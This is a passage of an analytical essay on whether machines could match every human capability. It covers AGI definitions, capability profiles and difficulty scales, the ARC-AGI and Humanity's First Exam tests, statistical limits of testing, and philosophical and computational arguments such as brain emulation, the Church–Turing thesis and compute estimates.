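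The proposed replacement still measures AI largely against humans. Goldfeder and colleagues define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Taken literally, the first half of the definition requires more than inclusion, because the AI must be able to exceed humans at each task. That is impossible for some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, which AI Impacts notes people can already play perfectly. The definition also requires less than inclusion in one respect, because the AI need not master all human tasks at once. A child might be able to become either a surgeon or a concert violinist but not both, and an AI that was adaptable in the same way could satisfy the definition without ever having more than a fraction of H at one time.

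### One machine or all of them?

The machine set M has the same ambiguity. AI Impacts defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together reach human level at virtually all tasks. Under this definition, a chess program, a translation model and a towel-folding robot all contribute to M, and no single machine needs to do everything. Expecting one system to do it all is a stronger claim.

Goldfeder and colleagues think that specialized AI systems will outperform any single generalist, so the same AI shouldn't both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They also cite evidence that training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity.

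None of this shows that one machine couldn't have every capability in H. The theorem covers all possible problems, and they themselves say that people face only a tiny part of these. A generalist machine would also need to fold laundry only as well as a person does, even if a specialised robot did it better.

It isn't always clear what counts as one machine. Some models already send each query to specialised parts of themselves, and a company could route queries among a thousand separate programs in a similar way and sell the result as a single system. That might be good enough for tasks that use one skill at a time. But a nurse helping a patient out of bed has to lift, notice signs of pain and explain what will happen next, all at the same time. A lifting robot, a camera that detects pain and a chatbot could each do their part perfectly and still be unable to do the job together. So pooling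 the abilities of separate machines can overstate what they could do together, just as it can with people.

The capability envelope applies to machines as well. A thousand copies of the (6, 6) machine still average (6, 6), while a group of different machines could combine their strengths as the coders and writers do. But AI agents have often struggled to work together. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because agents lost information when handing work to each other. They also report that in September 2026 OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier of AI to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents working for long stretches.

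Bodies and tools matter as much as the number of machines. A language model can't tie a shoelace without a robot, even if it can describe the knot. If M contains only software, every physical skill in H is in the remainder, and the inclusion claim is trivially false. In a fair comparison, both humans and machines have the equipment the task requires, just as surgery counts as a human capability even though surgeons need scalpels.

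Human help has to be excluded. Otherwise, a machine that could hire a person to tie laces would, in a sense, be able to tie laces, and it could do almost anything else people do for pay in the same way. Machine capabilities would then include human ones almost trivially. The definition of high-level machine intelligence avoids this by requiring machines to work without human help.

### The human set keeps growing

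Tools and training also change what people can do. In 1850 nobody could fly an aeroplane, and now many thousands of people can. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that anyone checking whether a system met this definition would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. Machine capabilities could include every human capability one year and not the next, if people learned to do something that no machine could yet do. The human set can also shrink, for instance when the last speaker of a language dies.

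AI is now one of the tools that make H grow. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals working with AI produced work as good as that of two-person human teams. In the version of the coding example where each member does what suits them, a coder becomes more capable, without learning to write any better, by leaving the writing to the (6, 6) machine. The pair has a competence of 7.2, while two of the machines together reach only 6.

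If such partnerships count as human capabilities, H would grow with almost every advance in M, because a person directing a machine can usually do whatever the machine can. Machines alone could then match people only once a human partner no longer added anything. In chess, that happened about a decade after machines began to beat every human player, and there could be a similar delay in other fields.

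H can be kept from moving with M by defining it for a fixed date and set of tools, for example as whatever people could do in 2026 without AI. This is the natural choice for someone asking whether machines could do the things people do. Someone who wants to know whether people will still have anything to contribute should compare machines working alone with people who have the best AI available.

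## How can the two sets be compared?

The percentage of tasks in H that are also in M depends on how the tasks are described. Suppose a list of human tasks consists of nine kinds of arithmetic and "tie shoelaces". A computer without hands can do nine of the ten, or 90%. Someone could just as reasonably split the last entry into 91 tasks, such as tying wet laces, tying football boots and tying a child's shoes. The same computer can then do 9 of the 100 tasks, or 9%.

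No list of tasks could be complete, either, because "add 2 and 3" and "add 2 and 4" are different tasks and there are infinitely many numbers to add. Whether machines lack any human capability doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the tasks, as long as "tie shoelaces" means all kinds of shoelaces. But nobody can test an unlimited number of tasks one by one, and saying that machines are "90% of the way there" makes no sense without some way of weighting the tasks. Some researchers therefore try to reduce tasks to a few underlying abilities, while others look for tasks that people find easy and machines get wrong.

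### Ten abilities instead of endless tasks

Different tasks often draw on the same ability. Reading a map and packing a car boot, for example, both take spatial reasoning. If success at any task depended only on an agent's levels on a few such abilities, a machine that surpassed people on all of them could do all their tasks, including tasks nobody had tested.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a capability profile of this kind. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of test results. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on certain others, and psychologists use a statistical method, factor analysis, to find a smaller number of abilities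 that could explain these patterns.

Hendrycks and colleagues use ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI. They describe the tasks a model must be able to do but don't fix a set of questions, so anyone can judge a model by hand, though two judges might arrive at different totals. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
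|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a short list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a conversation was about yesterday | 0 | 0 |
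| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Even a score of 100 wouldn't mean that M includes H. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities, such as motor skill and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. They also compare machines with one well-educated adult, not with the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. A model could score 100 without being able to tie a shoelace or do the work of a trained surgeon.

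The total can also hide a complete lack of some ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing long-term memories, so it would have to learn the context of its work afresh each time. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile, and they acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. If long-term storage counted for a quarter of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 47.5%. With the harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues use for firms, its score would be zero. That would be too low for a machine that only translates letters, but about right for an assistant that has to remember last week's decisions.

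Developers often work around a weakness instead of removing it. A model that can't store memories can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that recalls facts incorrectly can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make models seem more general than they are. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they say it fails for tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

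The inclusion claim is only about what an agent can reliably do, so a workaround that succeeds is as good as the ability it replaces. A person with a poor memory can still keep appointments by using a diary. But if the workaround fails on longer tasks, those tasks stay in the remainder, and a test of short questions won't reveal them.

The scores date from October 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Models have improved greatly since then, so the table is better evidence of how uneven a model's capabilities can be than of what today's best models lack.

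### Measuring difficulty by how many people succeed

A score of 7 for reasoning doesn't show whether a model reasons like a typical adult or like one person in a thousand. Measuring the difficulty of the tasks can help. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, give the analogy of an athlete who can jump two metres, which is enough to predict that she will fail at three. Knowing that she clears 85% of her jumps is much less useful without knowing how high the bars were.

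ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to measure how demanding test questions are. It uses written scales for 18 kinds of mental demand, each running from level 0 to level 5 and above. A language model applies these scales to rate how much of each ability a question requires. A logic puzzle might be rated 4 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge. Evaluators can then estimate a machine's level on each ability by finding the demand level at which it starts to fail.

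But level 4 for reasoning and level 4 for knowledge may not be equally hard for people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give the levels a common meaning by tying them to the share of the world's population who would succeed:

L = −log_B(p)

Here L is the level of a question, and p is the proportion of people who would answer it correctly. B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With B = 10, a question everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2, because 0.01 is 10⁻².

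To check whether ADeLe's levels behave like this, Romero and colleagues collected text-only questions with known human success rates from five sources:

- PISA, an international school test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for younger pupils
- ICAR, a public collection of reasoning questions
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study
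- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions for testing language models

None of the groups who took these tests is a fair sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore gave language models each question, its human success rate and a description of the people who had taken it. The models had to estimate how many people worldwide would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and language. For each ability, the researchers then took the questions that demanded it most and measured how quickly estimated success fell as ADeLe's level rose.

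The resulting base, B, was about 32 for volume (roughly how much material a question involves), 17 for attention and 5.1 for knowledge. Going up two levels makes success about 1,000 times rarer for volume (32²) but only about 26 times rarer for knowledge (5.1²). A machine at level 3 on both would look balanced on ADeLe's original scales, even though far fewer people could match it on volume than on knowledge.

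For comprehension and for spatial reasoning, B was close to 1, so questions that ADeLe rated as more difficult were barely harder for people. For understanding other minds, people tended to find the higher-rated questions easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few difficult questions. The levels for these abilities can't yet show how rare a machine's performance would be among people.

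The method's main weakness is its reliance on language models to estimate success rates that nobody has measured. Romero and colleagues tested this step by giving the models results from one subgroup, such as younger people, and having them predict the results of everyone who took the test. The predictions worked well on ICAR, with an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 points when the subgroup's own results were used as the estimate.

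On TIMSS, which covers many more countries, the models' average errors were 12 to 16 points. Their estimates correlated with the true success rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. So the adjustment made the ranking of questions by difficulty less accurate on the more diverse test. Estimating results for the whole world is harder still, because the world's population includes many people unlike anyone who took these tests, and no true figures exist to check the estimates against.

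The scale is also too short for the larger versions of H. With B = 10, one person in 100,000 can do a task at level 5, which is still about 80,000 people worldwide. If H contains everything that the best person at each task can do, the scale would have to extend almost to level 10, or one person in eight billion. Test results from ordinary samples can't show how difficult such tasks are.

### Do human abilities fit machines?

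A short test of an ability is informative about people because their skills tend to go together. An adult who writes good essays can almost certainly say which letter is missing from "do_r". In Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, GPT-4 earned full marks for writing but none for questions like this about letters. GPT-5 passed both, but GPT-4's results show that a high score on part of an ability is weaker evidence about the rest of that ability in a machine than in a person.

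Factor analysis also finds only abilities on which people differ. If everyone could do something equally well, it would produce no differences in test scores, and so no factor. A list of abilities made this way could leave out things that people take for granted and machines lack. Prunty and colleagues observe that employers similarly look for the skills that distinguish one candidate from another, and assume that every adult shares the same basic perception, reasoning and communication. Employers can't assume this about a machine. Prunty and colleagues therefore chose 18 abilities for their role in everyday work, not for how well they separate one worker from another.

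A third problem is that tests written for people are usually short, and the questions, or very similar ones, are often in language models' training data. A model might pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by matching the questions to examples from training and then fail in a new situation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to guard against this.

Still, human difficulty is relevant to machines. Romero and colleagues cite experiments on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which language models were more likely to fail on problems that are harder for humans. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and found bigger differences between abilities than between families of models. Different companies' models therefore have similar strengths and weaknesses, and a profile built from human abilities can show them.

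A profile can summarise what a machine is good at and help predict how it will do on similar tasks. But scoring at least as high as humans on every ability in the profile would show that a machine has every human capability only if the list of abilities is complete. If a machine fails a task that should be easy given its profile, either the list is incomplete or the evaluators' measurements are flawed.

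### Looking for easy tasks that machines fail

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, check for such failures directly. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are new to the solver and need very little background knowledge, so memorised facts help little. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI.

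The gap on the grid puzzles has closed quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition for systems that run on limited hardware. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The largest commercial models score even higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

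A high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles doesn't show that a system can reason about everything. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% after training from scratch. Such a model can't do most of what people do, so quite narrow methods can solve at least some of the puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve every game. The best models scored under 1% at launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, but by September GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the games. It also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The year before, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 no marks for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, a much simpler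 version of the same skill.

These results depend heavily on how a model keeps track of what it has done. ARC Prize's standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. Another setup, the "provider adapter", also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
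| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter scores matter more for deciding what belongs in M, because a capability belongs there if a machine reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. Making a model play without the adapter is a little like making a person play while forgetting everything they haven't written down. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms.

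Written notes can also work well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that save confirmed and rejected rules in files they can consult later. The agents scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a single graphics processor and no internet access. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust this sort of workaround, but for games of this length it evidently does much of what memory would do.

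### Getting easy questions right every time

Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind, looks for failures on even simpler tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with mistakes that people had shared on social media and used these to work out which basic skills to test. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that each question was easy to explain, that people could answer it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd. The final exam has 544 questions, in groups of one original and three close variants.

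The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the five models' average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

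Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and so will a person with the same error rate. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, which is a much lower standard than never making a mistake. A fair comparison would require asking people the same questions as many times and counting their mistakes too.

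With four tries, each of the five best models succeeded at least once in every group. So the exam hasn't shown that there is any kind of question these models can never answer. But they answer some questions less reliably than one would expect, and whether those questions belong in the remainder depends on the reliability threshold.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less on these questions than on questions about text and symbols, which suggests that the models often misread the picture. A person who miscounts the mugs can look again, but longer reasoning won't help a model much if it keeps relying on the same misreading.

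The scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused errors. But that selection makes the exam useful for finding what might be in the remainder. Google DeepMind is continuing the search with a public contest. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that it offers $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks that leading models get wrong.

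### What success on a test can prove

One capability that machines clearly lack is enough to show that inclusion doesn't hold yet, but no finite test can show that it does. Successes can at least limit how common failures are. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 tasks at random from some large collection and a machine succeeds at all of them. If the machine really failed at a fraction f of the collection, its chance of getting through all 1,000 would be

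(1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance of a perfect result falls to 5% when the true failure rate, f, is about 0.003. If the rate were any higher, a perfect result would happen less than one time in twenty, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3%. More generally, the upper limit on the failure rate after n successes and no failures is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million successes in a row.

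In a collection of a million tasks, a failure rate of just 0.3% means 3,000 failed tasks. Testing a sample can also miss rare tasks. If a type of task makes up one in 10,000 of the collection, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of leaving it out. Missing a rare task hardly matters to someone who wants a machine for everyday office work, but the inclusion claim covers rare capabilities as much as common ones.

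The limit also applies only to the collection that the evaluator sampled. A perfect score on tasks drawn from office work doesn't show whether a machine can tie shoelaces or comfort a friend. Nobody has a complete list of human capabilities, so nobody can draw a random sample from H as a whole. The ARC-AGI games and the questions in Humanity's Last Exam aren't random samples of human tasks either, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't yield such a limit for human capabilities in general.

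A determined search can be more convincing than random sampling, although it gives no exact figure. If thousands of people with a financial incentive looked for an easy task that machines fail and found none, that would be better evidence of inclusion than a thousand successes on ordinary tasks. The search would still miss any task that nobody thought to try or that the format ruled out, such as tying a shoelace in a contest held on a screen.

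### Changing the test after a machine passes it

When a machine passes a test of intelligence, people often decide that the test didn't require intelligence after all, a habit known as the AI effect. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI "continually shift" as AI masters tasks that people once thought needed human intellect. They hope a fixed list of abilities will make the criteria harder to shift.

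There can be good reasons to replace a test. Researchers were right to stop trusting BERT's high score on inference once they discovered the shortcuts it used. A test can also become too easy to distinguish between models. ARC Prize is developing a fourth version of its test for early 2027, which Faisal says will require systems to come up with new ideas. If the aim is to find out what machines still can't do, it makes sense to move on from a task once they have learned to do it.

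But constantly replacing tests can give a misleading impression of how much is left. Researchers prefer tests that current machines fail, so the newest ones nearly always show a large gap. In March 2026, models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who looked only at that test might have thought that the models could barely reason, when they already had thousands of other capabilities. People may also keep talking about a gap after it has closed. The website of SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, has the heading "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", but its makers have crossed out "Still Surpasses" and the claim that ordinary people did better than every model tested. The human score behind that claim, 83.7%, came from only nine people.

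The inclusion claim doesn't depend on what counts as intelligence. Playing chess well is in both H and M, whether or not it takes intelligence. But people can change the description of a task much as they change the definition of intelligence. Once a machine can comfort a friend, someone might add that the comforter has to care. That describes another human capability, but the machine has still succeeded at the original task. Both tasks belong on the list, and evaluators can avoid much of the argument by writing down the conditions and the pass mark before they test the machine.

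## Why think a machine could match every human capability in principle?

Nobody can test machines on every human capability, but an argument about what produces those capabilities might cover them all at once. The usual one goes like this:

1. Physical systems, namely people with their bodies and tools, produce every human capability.
2. Whatever one physical system does, people could in principle build another to do.
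3. Nothing suggests that human brains are the only systems that can do what they do, or the best.
4. So for every human capability, people could in principle build a machine that has it.

AI Impacts argues that existing brains prove that systems with human abilities are physically possible. No single brain has every human ability, so AI Impacts uses all human brains taken together as its example.

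The obvious objection to the first premise is that the mind isn't physical and changes what the brain does. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) replies that every organ of the body seems to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, and that the brain is probably no exception. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways nobody could reproduce, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. A non-physical consciousness that didn't affect behaviour wouldn't undermine the argument, because an agent's capabilities depend only on what it succeeds at.

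The second premise has exceptions. A machine that weighed evidence exactly as a juror does still wouldn't be a juror under present law. The argument can therefore cover only capabilities that depend on what an agent does, not on being human.

The third premise matters because if people did everything as well as physics allows, only a perfect machine could match them. People do seem close to the limit at a few things, such as choosing lunch from a menu, but AI Impacts thinks much better performance is possible at others, such as the board game Go. Brains also evolved under limits on energy use and head size that don't apply to computers. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times a second.

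Some limits apply to any mind, however fast. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that small errors grow so quickly in forecasts of weather or politics that extra intelligence eventually stops helping much, but points out that people may be far from that limit. In one forecasting project, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did 100 days ahead. Most people therefore have room to improve, though the human set H may include the best forecasters too.

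### Copying the brain, repeating its history or finding another way

The most direct way for a machine to match a brain is to emulate it, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the result would be artificial intelligence. This argument requires the first two claims to be true, but it doesn't require any other design for a mind to work. The simulation must also capture everything about the brain that matters, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that anyone could model such a complex system well enough.

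A faithful copy of a person is attractive because it would have all of that person's mental abilities, including ones nobody had listed or understood. But it would have only those abilities. Chalmers argues for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a much weaker claim than that machines could have every human capability. Covering every capability this way would require copying a surgeon, a violinist, a Karakalpak speaker and a great many others, and giving the copies suitable bodies.

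Nobody is close to copying a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides the work into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the emulation with a body. Scanners outside the skull can monitor a whole human brain but can't pick out individual neurons.

Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and other partners have mapped a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*). The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

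Programmers soon connected the fly map to video games, but nobody has uploaded a fly, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find don't run the full loop from sensing to movement. One of the demonstrations plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, but its creator admitted that it had been trained too much on one track and couldn't play others.

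Lifelike behaviour doesn't prove that a copy of a brain is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring map of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. That is a success if walking is the only goal, but a copy of a brain is meant to reproduce abilities nobody has tested as well, and this model's walking gives no reason to expect it to have a fly's other abilities.

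People could try to repeat the process that produced the brain instead of copying the brain itself. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. They could do this without understanding or scanning brains, but only if the process is repeatable, and evolution may have needed an extremely complicated history or an enormous amount of luck.

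Our existence is poor evidence against the luck objection. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about it will be living on one of those planets. Chalmers suggests rewording the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This clarifies what an opponent has to deny, but leaves open how much luck was involved.

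Repeating evolution might also produce the wrong abilities. A machine that evolved in a different environment could be as intelligent as people overall and still be very bad at telling jokes. Evolution alone also doesn't produce violinists, who need years of lessons, so builders would have to repeat something like childhood and culture as well.

A third route is to reach the same results by other means. Chess programs beat people partly by examining millions of positions a second, which no human player does. This route depends on one part of the third premise, that brains aren't the only systems that can do what brains do. Existing programs show that this route works for chess, but they aren't evidence that a machine could comfort a friend.

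AI Impacts argues more broadly from the variety of things machines already do. Current methods can produce systems that recognise images and write at some level, so it would be somewhat surprising if matching people at these tasks required methods so different that nobody could ever find them. This argument is weaker for abilities that machines have barely begun to acquire. In 2010, Chalmers doubted that writing an intelligent program by hand would work but thought machine learning might, and most of the progress since then has come from machine learning.

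An objection to one route doesn't rule out the others. If scanning a human brain in enough detail were impossible, people could still train machines to do what brains do. Different routes could also work for different capabilities.

### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical version

The Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by hand, following fixed rules. In the 1930s, people who did this work were called "computers". In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed exact definitions of what such a person could calculate. People sometimes cite the thesis as proof that a computer could do whatever a brain does, which is a much broader claim.

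The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a method as "effective" if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions that give the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to follow them with only pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method.

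The Church-Turing thesis implies that machines can match one human capability in principle, since a machine with enough time and memory can calculate anything that people can calculate by rote. It doesn't cover anything that people do by insight, or anything they do with their hands besides writing.

According to the physical version, which is about nature instead of human clerks, a Turing machine with the right program can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The encyclopedia calls this the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, who each proposed something similar in 1985. If it is true, and a brain is a finite physical system, a computer with enough time and memory could simulate a brain.

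The evidence for the original thesis doesn't support the physical one. Church, Turing and others defined effective methods in very different ways, yet all their definitions picked out the same calculations. That agreement is a good reason to think they had correctly described what a clerk can do, but not that no physical process can do more.

For example, a machine that took half as long over each step as over the one before would finish infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step took. It could then work out whether any given program would ever stop running, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every program. Such a machine may well be physically impossible, but that wouldn't follow from facts about what clerks can compute with pencil and paper.

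The physical thesis is still an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a standard wave equation allows behaviour that no Turing machine could simulate, even when the starting conditions are computable. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

Machines might be able to match every human capability even if digital computers could not. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that brains use quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build a machine that uses those processes too, since a machine doesn't have to be a digital computer.

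Even if the physical thesis were true, it wouldn't show that machine capabilities could include every human capability, because it sets no limit on how long a simulation may take. A computer that took a century to work out a brain's next sentence would satisfy the thesis but couldn't hold a conversation.

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, defends a more cautious claim, that there is currently no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI won't succeed. Rapaport sets physical limits aside and believes that only a proof that some part of cognition isn't computable could provide such a reason. This leaves the possibility open but gives little positive reason to believe in it.

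### From possible to feasible

Something can be physically possible even if no one can make it. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as it did at Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes. This is possible, because it just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it.

Engineers who tried to recreate "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" would face two obstacles. The phrase identifies an arrangement of water but doesn't specify where each drop was. And even if they had a fairly detailed description, tiny errors would grow until their waterfall looked nothing like the original. AI Impacts thinks neither obstacle applies to building superhuman AI, so it takes the possibility of such a system as strong evidence that people could build one.

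The second obstacle is less serious for a machine that only has to match human abilities. An emulated brain would soon have different thoughts from the original, but it could still speak the same languages and play the same sonatas. Similarly, an artificial waterfall could turn a mill as well as Niagara could without each drop falling in the same place.

The first obstacle is harder to dismiss, because "a program that can comfort a friend" describes a goal but not how to write the program. AI Impacts mentions a similar problem from cryptography. A hash function turns any file into a short code. Checking whether a given file produces a given code is easy, but finding a file that does can be practically impossible. Likewise, people may be able to recognise a program that works without being able to find one.

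But the two searches differ in whether a near miss helps. With a good hash function, a file that is almost right produces a completely different code, which gives no clue about what to try next. With most skills, a program that is closer to right performs slightly better. Machine learning depends on this because it improves a system through many small changes, and evolution did something similar. So feasibility is most doubtful for capabilities where partial success is hard to recognise or where attempts are slow and expensive.

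AI Impacts notes that people already create human brains by having children, but they do it without knowing how to design a brain, and it doesn't follow that they could create an equally capable system of another kind.

Even if people could build a machine for every capability, they might choose not to. AI Impacts expects large economic rewards for machines that do most human work, but a robot that ties shoelaces with its teeth would earn little. Chalmers lists disinclination, disasters and deliberate prevention among the things that could stop people from building machines they are able to build.

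### How much computing power would it take?

Feasibility also depends on how powerful a computer would be required. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) measures this in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. The main method is to estimate the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. Another method finds an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the physical limits on how much computation that energy could power.

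In 2020, Carlsmith concluded that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could more likely than not perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. These are one researcher's judgments, based on conversations with more than 30 experts, and neuroscientists don't agree on how much computation is needed.

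Current machines are large by comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest AI data centre, with the computing power of about 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI counts each H100 as performing about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with low-precision, 8-bit numbers.

| | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" estimate | 10¹⁵ |
| One H100 chip | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
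| Level that Carlsmith thought probably sufficient (over 90%) | 10²¹ |
| Colossus 2 | 2.9 × 10²¹ |

One chip already exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate, yet nobody can make a single chip do everything a brain does. Either the estimate is too low or something besides processing speed is missing. Carlsmith warned that the right software might be very hard to create, and that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. The chip figures are also theoretical peaks, and a data centre's owner may divide its capacity among many jobs.

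Creating software can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that used about a billion times as many operations in training as it uses to classify one picture. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so if matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, matching those 30 years would take roughly 10²⁴ operations. Colossus 2 could perform that many in about six minutes at its peak. If matching a brain takes 10²¹ operations a second, Colossus 2 would need about eleven years. But a machine would also need a way to learn as much from a lifetime's experience as a person does, and finding one by repeating evolution would mean simulating a vast number of lifetimes.

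### From each capability to all of them

The argument concludes that for each human capability, some machine could have it. It doesn't follow that a single machine could have them all, just as every lock on a street can have a key without one key opening every lock.

Chalmers warns against assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have all the other abilities too. A measure of intelligence might correlate strongly with the ability to calculate but much less with wisdom.

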